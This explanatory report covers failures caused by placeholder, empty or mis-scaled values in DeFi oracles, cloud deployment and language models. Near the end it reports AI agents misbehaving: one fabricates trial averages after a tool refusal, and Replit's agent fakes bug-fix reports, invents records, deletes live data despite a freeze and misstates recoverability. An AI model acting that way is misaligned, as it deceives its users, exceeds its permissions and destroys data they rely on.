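Venus lost $11 million according to The Record, $13 million according to DefiLlama, and $13.5 million according to *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt* on Web3 Is Going Just Great, a site that records failures in the industry. Venus paused its platform and survived. Blizz lost $6 million according to DefiLlama and about $8.3 million according to Web3 Is Going Just Great. This was everything Blizz held, and it had no reserves to repay anyone and did not plan to reopen.

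The accounts also differ on why the feed stopped. Web3 Is Going Just Great links the pause to the shutdown of LUNA's own blockchain, whereas Chainlink pointed to the minimum price. The $0.107 figure suggests that the lending programs were using the last price posted above the minimum. If so, they could have detected the problem, because Chainlink's feeds record when each price was last updated, and a program can refuse a price that is too old. A program can also treat a price close to the known minimum as missing, but Venus and Blizz used the price they received.

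### Aave's protective price cap

Aave, another large lending program, had a limit that was supposed to stop prices from being too high. One of the assets it accepts as collateral is wstETH, a token that represents interest-earning deposits of ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The interest accumulates inside the token, so its value in ether rises slowly, by about 0.06–0.08% a week. A sudden jump would probably mean that someone was manipulating the rate in order to borrow too much. Aave therefore calculates a cap and uses it in place of the reported rate whenever the reported rate is higher:

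cap = stored rate + permitted daily growth × days since the stored rate's date

By March 2026 nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year. This caused no trouble because the stored date was also old, so the cap allowed for a year of growth. On 10 March a program run by Chaos Labs, a company that managed risk settings for Aave, updated both numbers. It changed the date to a week before the update. The stored rate had to rise by 6.1% to match that date, but a safety rule on the blockchain limited increases to 3% every three days, so the rate remained too low for its new date.

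The reported percentages make it possible to reconstruct the cap approximately:

| | Value in ether |
|---|---|
| Stored rate before the update | 1.157 |
| Stored rate after a 3% rise | 1.192 |
| Cap, with one week of permitted growth | 1.194 |
| Real rate | 1.229 |

LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, an independent review by another risk adviser to Aave, puts the error at 2.85%. The cap and the rule limiting changes to the stored rate had both worked as designed.

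Rekt's *Aave* reports that Chaos Labs' system submitted the update at 11:46 UTC and a second program carried it out one Ethereum block (about 12 seconds) later. No person reviewed the update. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts.

An error of less than 3% was enough because these customers had borrowed close to their limits. Borrowing ether against wstETH usually carries little risk because their prices rise and fall together, and Aave therefore allows larger loans for such pairs. Suppose the limit is 95%, and a customer has deposited 100 wstETH and borrowed 114 ether. The debt is 92.8% of the collateral's value at the real rate but 95.5% at the capped rate, so the customer loses part of the deposit.

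The two risk advisers disagreed about how serious a failure this was. In its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update but called the cause a "narrow edge case" that could arise only because the stored rate was so old. It pointed to thousands of earlier updates without an incident. LlamaRisk replied that the 3% rule was a known, fixed property of the program and that anyone could have reproduced the error in a simulation. It said that comparing the new cap with the current rate would have been enough to catch the error, and noted that this was the new program's first update.

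LlamaRisk has an interest here because it was asking for the power to co-sign such updates. But its technical point is hard to dispute, and Chaos Labs itself promised to add a check to stop the cap from falling below the current rate plus some expected growth. The long record of other updates is weak evidence about a program on its first run.

Chaos Labs argued more convincingly against another proposal, to pause liquidations whenever the capped price dropped unusually far below the reported one. The cap protects against a false reported rate, so it must be able to sit below that rate. A pause triggered by the gap could interfere with this protection during an attack. Checking the settings before each update avoids this problem, because the reported rate is probably sound at that time.

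BeInCrypto reports that Aave recovered 141.5 ether through a refund mechanism and another 13 in fees, and that its treasury would cover the remaining gap of up to 345. These amounts total about 500 ether, or roughly $1 million at the time. The sum is much smaller than $26 million because the liquidators had also paid off the customers' debts. The customers lost the bonus and the difference between the capped price and the real one.

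### Moonwell's missing multiplication

Three weeks before the Aave incident, the lending program Moonwell priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. The token was cbETH, which represents interest-earning ether held at the exchange Coinbase. According to Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026), the error came with a change to the oracle settings on 15 February 2026. The correct calculation has two parts:

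- Price of cbETH in ether × price of ether in dollars = price of cbETH in dollars
- 1.12 × about $1,960 = about $2,200

The new configuration left out the second factor. It passed on 1.12, the price in ether, and the lending program read it as dollars.

Bots began repaying about a dollar of debt for each cbETH they took. They seized 1,096.317 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the real price and about $1,230 at Moonwell's. The borrowers no longer had any reason to repay the rest of their loans, which left $1.78 million of bad debt. Rekt's *Moonwell* (2026) describes "four minutes of chaos" before Moonwell's risk manager cut the limit on borrowing cbETH. Until then, anyone could also deposit a few dollars and borrow cbETH at the false price.

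In its recovery plan, as reported by MEXC, Moonwell counts about 181 borrowers with net losses totalling about $2.68 million between 14 and 18 February. It offers to pay them $310,000 immediately and the rest over 12 months from future income.

This was a unit error and not a placeholder in the strict sense, because 1.12 was the correct price of cbETH in ether. Like the hospital heights recorded in metres, it could be converted to the right value by multiplying, but the conversion required the current dollar price of ether. If ether had lost half its value overnight, the correct dollar price of cbETH would have halved too, while Moonwell's oracle would still have shown 1.12.

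Like a program that receives a placeholder, the lending program had a positive number in the right field and no sign of an error. Checking an invariant would have exposed the mistake. A cbETH contains one ether plus interest, so it should normally cost at least about as much as ether, but Moonwell's price was lower by a factor of nearly 2,000. Comparing the old and new prices before the switch would also have exposed it, because changing a setting should not reduce the price of cbETH by 99.95%.

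#### The AI model's part in the code

Much of the attention went to who had written the code. Rekt reports that the record of the change listed Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, as a co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says the model "co-authored faulty code". The entry's title makes a stronger claim than its text, since co-authored code is not the same as AI-generated code. The entry's summary is AI-generated.

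Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* says more cautiously that an AI tool at least partly developed the changes. The security auditor who first drew attention to the model later softened his view, saying that an experienced human programmer could have made the same mistake and that more thorough testing should have caught it.

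A co-author label shows that the developer used the model, but not which of them left out the multiplication or whether the model had the information to know that a second price was needed. Moonwell's history also makes it hard to attribute the loss to AI alone. A different mispriced asset had cost it almost $3.7 million in November 2025, and Rekt counts three oracle failures in just over four months, totaling about $7.8 million of bad debt. The evidence supports saying that a model helped write the faulty change and that Moonwell's checks did not stop it, but how much the model contributed to the error is unknown.

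### Size, speed and reversibility

The cases differ widely in how wrong the value was, how fast others acted on it and whether anyone could undo the result:

| Case | Value used | Realistic value | Speed | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub quotes, 2010 | $0.01 (Accenture) | About $40 | Minutes | Yes, if 60% or more from the earlier price |
| Venus and Blizz, 2022 | $0.107 | $0.01 and falling | Within a day | No |
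| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | $1 | Different for each option | Minutes after the opening | Many trades cancelled or repriced |
| Citigroup credit, 2024 | $81 trillion | $280 | Found after 90 minutes | Yes, in full |
| Moonwell, 2026 | $1.12 | About $2,200 | About four minutes to the first response | No, repayment over a year |
| Aave, 2026 | 1.194 ether | 1.229 ether | About 12 seconds to take effect | No, but Aave promised compensation |

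The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Citigroup's credit was almost 300 billion times too large and cost the customer nothing, while Aave's cap was wrong by 2.85% and led to $26 million of liquidations. Very large errors are easier to notice, and Citigroup's was also only an entry in the bank's own books. At Aave, a small change in price pushed loans past a fixed limit, and the program liquidated them automatically.

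A general check for absurd prices would have caught Moonwell's $1.12 but probably not Aave's 1.194, since cryptocurrencies often move by 3% in a day. The rate between wstETH and ether is much steadier and usually takes about 40 weeks to change by 2.85%, so a check designed for that rate could have flagged the sudden drop as a fault.

Only someone with the authority to reverse a trade can do so. Stock exchanges know their members and can cancel trades under their rules, and a bank can correct its own ledger. On a blockchain, a completed liquidation is normally final, and the person who profited may be anonymous. The lending program can then only compensate its customers from its own money. Aave had a treasury for this, and Moonwell is relying mostly on future income. Blizz had neither, so its customers bore the loss.

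## Empty fields and records in automated software deployment

Large internet services run the same software on thousands of machines and control it with configuration data, such as lists of addresses, limits on customers' usage and rules for spotting attacks. One system generates this data, a second copies it to every machine, often within seconds, and a third acts on it, usually with no person in between. This speed lets a company steer traffic around a broken machine or respond to a new attack almost immediately, but it also means a blank field can spread worldwide before anyone has looked at it.

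Four large outages between 2024 and 2026 began with an empty value, or with a missing one that nobody had noticed. The details come mainly from the companies' own reports:

| Outage | What went out | What happened when a program read it | Spread | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A rule that needed a 21st field, when only 20 existed | Windows crashed | Millions of computers | About 99% within ten days |
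| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A policy with blank fields | The program that checks customers' requests crashed repeatedly | Worldwide | 40 minutes to 3 hours for most services |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), October 2025 | An address record with no addresses | Other programs could not find a central database | One region, many services | Under 3 hours for the database, 14.5 for most other services |
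| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A search request with a blank value | A server returned every customer's addresses, and a clean-up task began deleting them | A quarter of the addresses | About 5 hours |

At CrowdStrike and Google, a missing value crashed the program that needed it, while programs at AWS and Cloudflare accepted an empty value as valid and continued.

### Missing values that crash a program

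Every request that a customer's software makes to Google's cloud passes through a program named Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and has not exceeded a usage quota. On 12 June 2025, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, an automated update added a quota policy with some unintended blank fields, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. The blanks produced a null pointer, a reference that leads to no data, according to Google's full report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). A program that tries to follow a null pointer normally crashes. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

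Google had released the faulty code two weeks earlier, one region at a time, without problems because no policy had yet used it. The code had an emergency off switch but no feature flag, which lets engineers turn on a new function for a few users first. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty part within 40 minutes. In the largest regions, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

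A preliminary notice from Google (2025) lists more than 70 affected cloud products, along with Gmail, Drive and Meet, and reports a main outage of three hours. AppSheet, a tool for building apps, did not recover until 4 p.m. Google first reported the outage publicly about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its system for publishing such reports. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

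CrowdStrike's fault stayed hidden for longer. The company's security software watches Windows computers for signs of an attack and receives new detection rules in small data files. A rule can require a particular value in a field or use a wildcard, which matches anything. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a rule format introduced in February 2024 had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied values for only 20.

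The rules had 21 fields, but the software's list of values to check them against had only 20. The mismatch went unnoticed at first because all the rules in the 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in field 21, as did the first rules that customers received. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software did not need to look one up. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in that field. The software tried to read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

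CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) seems to describe the reverse mismatch, in which the software expected 20 fields and the update provided 21. The two accounts are compatible because the update contained conditions for 21 fields and the software had values for 20.

CrowdStrike's validation program checked rule files before release, and it approved this one. Engineers wrote the rules in a tool based on a definition file that listed 21 fields. The validator checked the rules against the same file, so it could not detect the mismatch between the definition and the software.

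The update crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair computers that had already crashed. Because the software loads early in Windows' start-up to catch attacks from the beginning, many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and someone had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that many systems came back within hours. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of systems were online, which is close to full recovery because the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

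### How "no filter" comes to mean "everything"

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites. Some customers bring their own internet addresses, in blocks called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet that it will accept traffic for them. Cloudflare's staff removed prefixes by hand at customers' request until February 2026, when the company automated the work with a clean-up task that regularly queried a server for the prefixes awaiting deletion and deleted them.

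Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, printed the code on both sides. The task's request ended in `?pending_delete`, with no value after the name. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, points out that the server expected `?pending_delete=true`. The server's code tested only whether the value was non-empty, so it would have treated four possible requests as follows:

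| End of the request | Value the server found | Prefixes returned |
|---|---|---|
| `/prefixes` | Empty | All |
| `/prefixes?pending_delete` | Empty | All |
| `/prefixes?pending_delete=true` | "true" | Those awaiting deletion |
| `/prefixes?pending_delete=false` | "false" | Those awaiting deletion |

In the fourth row, "false" passes the test because it is non-empty text. The first two rows are another case of the semipredicate problem. The function that fetches the value returns empty text both when the sender left the value blank and when the sender omitted the parameter.

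Many search functions work in a similar way:

```
function find(condition):
    if condition is empty:
        return every row
    return the rows that meet the condition

for each row in find(""):
    delete the row
```

When no filter is set, `find` returns every record. This makes sense on a shop's website, where someone who hasn't chosen a size or colour expects to see the whole stock. The programmer probably had shoppers in mind, so the same behaviour causes trouble when another program passes the results to a delete command.

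Programmers can't settle the matter by agreeing on what an empty filter "really" means, because logic supports two opposite answers:

- **Conditions that must all hold:** a row passes if c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ is true. With no conditions (n = 0) there is nothing for a row to fail, so every row passes.
- **Permitted values, of which one must match:** a row with value x passes if (x = v₁) ∨ (x = v₂) ∨ … ∨ (x = vₙ) is true. With no permitted values there is nothing to match, so no row passes.

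A safer function would return an error for an empty condition and make the caller write something like "ALL" to match every row. The shop's programmer would have to type one extra word, which seems well worth it for a delete command.

Cloudflare's task started at 17:56 UTC on 20 February. It withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes, making the websites and services on those addresses unreachable, before an engineer stopped it at 18:46. The task worked through the list gradually, at about 22 prefixes a minute, and would have needed more than three hours to finish. In 2022, an algorithm limited Citigroup's losses in much the same way by spreading its orders over the day.

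From 19:19, many customers could restore their own prefixes by switching them back on in Cloudflare's control panel. This did not work for about 300 prefixes, because the task had also deleted the settings connecting them to Cloudflare's products. Engineers restored the last of these at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their own timeline adds up to 5 hours and 7 minutes. Laravel (2026) reported that its hosting service Laravel Cloud, a Cloudflare customer, had an outage of about 3 hours and 15 minutes, although its applications and machines stayed healthy throughout.

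Before the release, engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, but they had not tested a background task that changed customers' data by itself. The test data was also not realistic enough to expose the error. The task was part of a company-wide programme to make changes safer by automating risky manual work.

### An empty record at AWS

Programs find each other on the internet through DNS, a directory that translates names into numerical addresses. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services depend on, and updates them automatically as machines join or fail. One component, the Planner, writes plans listing which machines each record should point to. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, independently apply the plans, so the system keeps working if one copy fails.

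AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two Enactors emptied the main record for the company's Northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of the latest.
3. Enactor A finally reached the main record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
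4. Enactor B, cleaning up after its own update, found that A's plan was many versions old and deleted it, along with every address in the record.

None of the steps was unreasonable, and neither Enactor had an instruction to publish an empty record. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a later talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, describes a race between three Enactors rather than the two in AWS's summary, but in both accounts the record ended up with no addresses.

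The record was empty from 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, and connections were back to normal by 2:40, but the knock-on effects lasted much longer. The system that manages AWS's rented computers needs DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers, and it had lost contact with many of them. When the database came back, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers that its attempts timed out. New machines then started without working network settings, so healthy equipment failed health checks and an automatic process removed it from service. Most services recovered by 2:20 p.m., though some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, waited until 4:05 the next morning.

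A smaller failure on the same night shows more clearly why an invalid response can be worse than an error. AWS's Support Center, where customers report problems, looks up account information in a separate system. If a lookup returned an error, the Support Center was designed to skip it and let the customer in. During the outage, the system returned invalid responses instead of errors, so the bypass did not activate and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

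A Google outage in London in October 2026 involved a reading that was correct but irrelevant. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a data centre had two mains supplies, A and B, and that engineers had disconnected B for repairs. On the morning of 20 October, a cable fault cut supply A. The controller for the emergency generators detected voltage on B, on the far side of the open circuit breaker, so it classed the building as powered and never started the generators. Staff tried to switch to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked this because of the same reading, and the batteries ran out.

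The main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. For the controller's purpose, the voltage on B was a degenerate output rather than a blank one, because it would have been the same whether or not the computers had electricity. A backup controller did not help because it ran the same logic on the same sensors, much as Ariane 5's backup guidance unit had run the same software. Engineers have since reconfigured the controller to check the breaker's position as well as the voltage.

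### Releasing data in stages

Google released its code region by region in May 2025 but then sent the policy that triggered the fault everywhere within seconds. CrowdStrike put each new version of its software through Microsoft's certification tests but treated rule files as configuration data, which could go straight to customers. Cloudflare released software gradually but was still extending the practice to configuration changes when its outage happened. At all three companies, new data could change what a program did as drastically as new code, but it went through fewer safeguards.

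All three companies have adopted or promised staged release for data. CrowdStrike now sends each rule to a small test group and then to successively wider groups, waiting after each step, and lets customers choose when and where to accept updates. Google said it would copy data around the world in increments, with time to detect problems, even where the business wants every region to match almost instantly. Cloudflare planned to release snapshots of its address database gradually, with an automatic stop if customers' services began to fail. Cloudflare has since announced on its engineering blog that the wider safety programme is complete, and it credits a new tool, Snapstone, with making configuration changes safer. Confirming the company's assessment would take a long period without similar outages.

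Suppose a security company updates a million computers in stages, sending a new file to 1% of them, expanding to 10% after an hour, and sending it to the rest an hour later. A file that crashes every computer would take down only 10,000 machines, but 900,000 machines would receive every good update two hours late. If the update blocks an attack that has already begun, that delay could be harmful. CrowdStrike created its rule files so that it could respond to new threats quickly.

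Staged release also works only if the fault shows up in an early stage. Google's staged release of the code in May did not reveal the fault because the code was not being used. AWS's error depended on the exact timing of two processes, so a trial in one region could easily have succeeded. The region's main DynamoDB address was a single record, so a change to it could not be limited to 1% of users.

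### Checking internal data and limiting large changes

A simple validity check seems more promising for a fault like AWS's. A live service always needs at least one address, so the system could reject any change that would leave the service's DNS record empty. AWS promised "additional protections to prevent the application of incorrect DNS plans" but didn't say what they would be. In the meantime, it switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide.

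Programmers commonly check data from customers but trust files from their own company's systems. The four outages are a good reason to check both. Google promised to stop its request-checking system from failing when it receives invalid or corrupt data. Cloudflare said it would define valid requests more strictly so that its systems could detect malformed ones.

CrowdStrike's changes are the most detailed:

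- When engineers build the software, a tool compares the number of fields in each rule format with the number of values supplied.
- The software checks that a field exists before reading it.
- Automated tests require a specific value in every field in turn, so that a wildcard can no longer hide a missing one.
- Every new rule goes through testing before release. Previously, CrowdStrike had stress-tested the rule format once, with a sample rule.

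The second check alone would have prevented the crashes, even with the wrong definition file. The last check addresses the old validator's weakness, since running a rule in the real software can reveal a mismatch that comparing the rule with the definition would miss. The Ariane 5 inquiry had recommended testing with real equipment for the same reason.

Cloudflare and AWS also plan to limit how much an automated process can change at once. Cloudflare's "circuit breaker" will stop the release of new data if too many prefixes disappear or if they disappear too quickly. Cloudflare has not published a threshold, but a limit of 1% of all prefixes would have stopped the clean-up task after about two minutes. People took 17 minutes to notice a problem and another 33 to stop it. AWS is adding a similar limit on how much equipment a failed health check can remove from service. Like the basket limit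 that Citigroup's London desk lacked, these limits work even if nobody knows why an instruction is wrong. However, they will sometimes block an urgent large change.

Google also decided that Service Control should let requests through if one of its checks breaks. This makes sense for usage quotas, because a few customers might briefly exceed their limits while everyone else keeps working. It would be a bad choice for permission checks, since it could expose customers' private data.

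### A marker string sent as an access key

The Cloudflare server took an empty value to mean that nobody had asked for a filter. Programs also make the opposite mistake, and assume that any value which isn't empty must be real. OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, can connect to models on Google's Vertex service in two ways. It can use an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the customer, or it can use login credentials already stored on the computer. Wu Long, in *When a Sentinel Value Becomes a Real API Key*, describes a function that returned the text `<authenticated>` to indicate that stored credentials were available. The code that made the connection worked roughly like this:

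```
key = get_key()            # returns "<authenticated>"
if key is not empty:
    connect using key
else:
    connect using the stored credentials
```

The marker was not empty, so the program sent it to Google as the key. Google rejected it and properly signalled the failure. OpenClaw then automatically switched to the next model on its list, and the user got an answer with no sign that anything had gone wrong. The person who reported the bug avoided it by removing the Google models from all scheduled jobs, and so gave up the model they had chosen.

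SynapseAI's *google-vertex provider* and *google-vertex provider broken with ADC auth*, two pages on a site that collects solutions to agent errors, describe the same fault. The second page links to a different report in OpenClaw's records from the one Wu Long cites, so users seem to have reported the fault at least twice. Both pages' titles contain an empty pair of quotation marks where the marker should be, probably because web browsers treat text in angle brackets as a formatting command.

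The marker may have been harmless at first. The *Changelog* (2026) of pi-ai, the library that OpenClaw uses to connect to models, shows that the Vertex connection began accepting API keys on 14 March 2026, as an alternative to stored credentials. Before then, the library would not have treated the marker as a key. If this explanation is right, one programmer chose a marker that worked, another later added a useful feature that gave the same field a new meaning, and neither made an obvious mistake.

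Wu Long recommends returning null instead of a marker string, which would have sent the program down the correct branch. But the marker was meant to distinguish a computer with stored credentials from one with none, and null can't do that. A more complete solution is to record the type of credential separately. OpenClaw's documentation describes such a format, in which a reference specifies whether a secret comes from an environment setting, a file or a program. During setup, OpenClaw also checks that an environment setting isn't empty, though `<authenticated>` would pass that check.

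Unfilled template text can end up in the field meant for an API key. In *My_gemini_api_key* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that an app built with Google's AI Studio had started sending the text MY_GEMINI_API_KEY instead of the real key. The user noticed because the connection failed. Some developers use marker strings on purpose. AlyusLabs' *pi-vertex-ai-provider*, an add-on for the Pi coding agent, sets the key to `gcp-vertex-credentials` to tell Pi to use stored credentials. Pi recognises this marker, but another program reading the same setting could send it to Google as a key.

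## How language models produce filler and nonsense

A language model rarely leaves a value blank, because of the way it generates text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer or the text reaches a length limit.

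A language model's probabilities for the next token always add up to 1, so it can always produce one, even when nothing in the input or the training data points to the right answer. The model can abstain only by writing something like "I don't know", which arrives through the same channel as a real answer (in-band signalling). A program that expects a name may therefore store that sentence as the name.

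### Repetition loops

Each new token depends on the text so far, including what the model has just written. If a sentence appears twice, a third copy becomes more likely, and each further copy can raise the probability again. If the chance of another copy is 90%, the model will write nine more on average before it moves on, and if the chance is 99%, it will write 99 more.

In August 2025, Google's Gemini got stuck repeating "I am a failure" after a long debugging session, according to Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025). Such loops can also stop an agent from delivering anything. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) reports that the coding tool Aider, running a DeepSeek model, delivered no software test in 53.4% of attempts, mostly because its reply repeated itself until it hit the output limit.

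The same model failed differently in another harness, OpenHands, where it delivered no test in 59.0% of attempts, mostly because it used up its 200 calls exploring the project. With the same model and call limit, the harnesses Codex CLI and Claude Code delivered a test after about 100 calls. The harness therefore has a large effect, even on a fault that seems to come from the model.

### Faults in the serving software

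Software that runs a model can also pick the wrong tokens. In February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with gibberish. OpenAI explained in its incident report that models handle tokens as numbers, and that a bug on certain chip configurations had produced slightly wrong numbers, which can stand for unrelated words.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. One gave high probabilities to tokens that rarely fit the context, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had obvious syntax errors. Another sometimes removed the most probable token from the list of candidates. The third sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts.

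Some users suspected that Anthropic was lowering Claude's quality to save money when demand was high. Anthropic denied ever doing this and blamed the bugs alone. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Claude runs on three hardware platforms, and the bugs caused different symptoms on each, which made users' reports hard to interpret. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company has since added a check for unexpected characters. The errors arose in the software around the model, so a more capable model would not have prevented them.

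### Required fields, refusals and unfilled templates

Developers often make a model's answer fit a form, so that another program can read it. The serving software can enforce this by setting the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scaling up the rest. In an invented example, a model has to extract the year of signing from a contract that doesn't give one, and the field accepts only years:

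| Possible answer | Model's probability | After the format rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 90% | Not allowed |
| 2024 | 5% | 50% |
| 2023 | 3% | 30% |
| 2022 | 2% | 20% |

The next program receives a year, probably 2024, with no indication that the model had assigned 90% probability to "unknown". A better model would not help, because the form does not accept "unknown", which is the correct answer. The rule against blank fields had the same effect when it led to an invented tax number in an employee's record.

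A model's refusal can end up in any field that accepts free text. Suppose a shop has a model summarise 10,000 customer reviews and stores each reply in a column named "summary". If the model declines to process one of them, the column will contain "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and format checks will not catch it.

A refusal can also prompt the next component to invent data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining the results of several weight-gain trials. When it requested the figures from one trial's web page, the tool replied that the numbers were in unreadable images and that it could not "fabricate or estimate" them. The agent then made up the averages, assuming a starting weight gain of about 2,800 grams, and reported a statistically significant effect. It did label the step a "reconstruction", and some of the other figures were genuine.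 The study found that such cases were rare.

Unfilled placeholders appear in two ways. The harness may fail to replace a slot such as {customer_name} before it sends the prompt, or the model may end a letter with "[Your Name]" because its training data contains many sample letters that end that way. The brackets in the letter show that something is missing, but this helps only if someone reads it before it goes out.

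### How often agents fill in missing parameters

Agents face required fields whenever they call a tool, because most tools need parameters such as a date or a region. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted the mistakes into five types:

- **Missing information:** the agent leaves out a parameter that the task needs.
- **Redundant information:** it adds a restriction nobody asked for, such as a limit on the number of results.
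- **Hallucinated name:** it uses a parameter that the tool does not have.
- **Task deviation:** the value has a valid form but does not match the task, such as the region "US" for a question about Australia.
- **Specification mismatch:** the value has the wrong type, range or format, such as "Australia" where the tool expects an abbreviation.

Task deviation is the most likely to cause a silent failure, because the tool accepts the value and correctly answers the wrong question.

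For each of four models, the researchers collected 600 cases and altered each one in 15 ways. Six changes affected the tool's documentation, for example by removing descriptions or stating the wrong data type. Four affected the user's request, and five the tool's replies. The table shows how often three of these changes led to an error:

| Model | First parameter deleted from the request: task deviation | Key names restyled in the tool's reply: task deviation | Wrong data type in the documentation: specification mismatch |
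|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.2% | 19.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.3% | 20.2% | 24.0% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 55.2% | 0.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 41.7% | 6.8% | 20.5% |

The middle column is a baseline because restyling a name (from "user_id" to "userId") should make no difference. The two GPT models still deviated in about a fifth of cases. Deleting a parameter raised the deviation rate by 31 to 55 percentage points over that baseline. The models left out a needed parameter in only about 3–10% of these cases, so they were much more likely to supply a wrong value than to leave the field empty.

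Some deletions did no harm. When the researchers removed the code "ja" from a request that mentioned "Japanese language (ja)", the models could still infer it from the language name. In other cases, the agent found a second tool that could supply the missing value.

The results probably overstate the problem for current agents. All four models are old, and the tests used single-turn conversations, so an agent could not get the missing value by asking the user. Hallucinated parameter names were already rare, at under 4% for every model and change.

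### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. One was 1 January, which people also seem to enter in drug-reaction reports when they know only the year.

Kalai and colleagues explain such guesses in two stages. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday appears once or never in the training data, the model has little basis for preferring the true date to the other 364. The researchers show that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

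This follows from a more general result. If a model is tested on sorting statements into valid ones and errors, with equal numbers of each, the rate at which it generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it sorts statements wrongly. Writing a correct statement is harder than recognising one because it requires ruling out all the incorrect alternatives.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage this. Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model answers 60 correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40. If it guesses, it will get about 10 more right and 30 wrong:

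| Scoring rule | Guesses on all 40 | Abstains on all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if correct, 0 otherwise | 70 | 60 |
| As above, but -1 for a wrong answer | 40 | 60 |
| As above, but -3 for a wrong answer | -20 | 60 |

Under the first rule, the model that makes 30 false statements scores higher than the one that makes none. The paper examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who picks the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to pick the one that guesses.

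Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 - t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, its expected score for answering is

p - (1 - p) × t/(1 - t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.75 it is 3. (The paper gives 2 for the second case, which doesn't match its own formula.)

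This argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Companies also train models on human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises other research proving that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, though a model can still avoid a false statement by abstaining. The same review cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well how likely their answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If so, these models already have much of the information they need to decide when to abstain, and better incentives could lead them to use it.

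### Invented data that hides a gap

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin spent several days testing Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's account, the agent filled a database with about 4,000 fictional people and used false reports to make unsolved bugs look fixed. Huxiu's *别让你的 AI Agent 学会掩盖错误* (2026), which draws on The Register's coverage, adds that the agent later deleted live data on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. It then wrongly told him the data could not be recovered.

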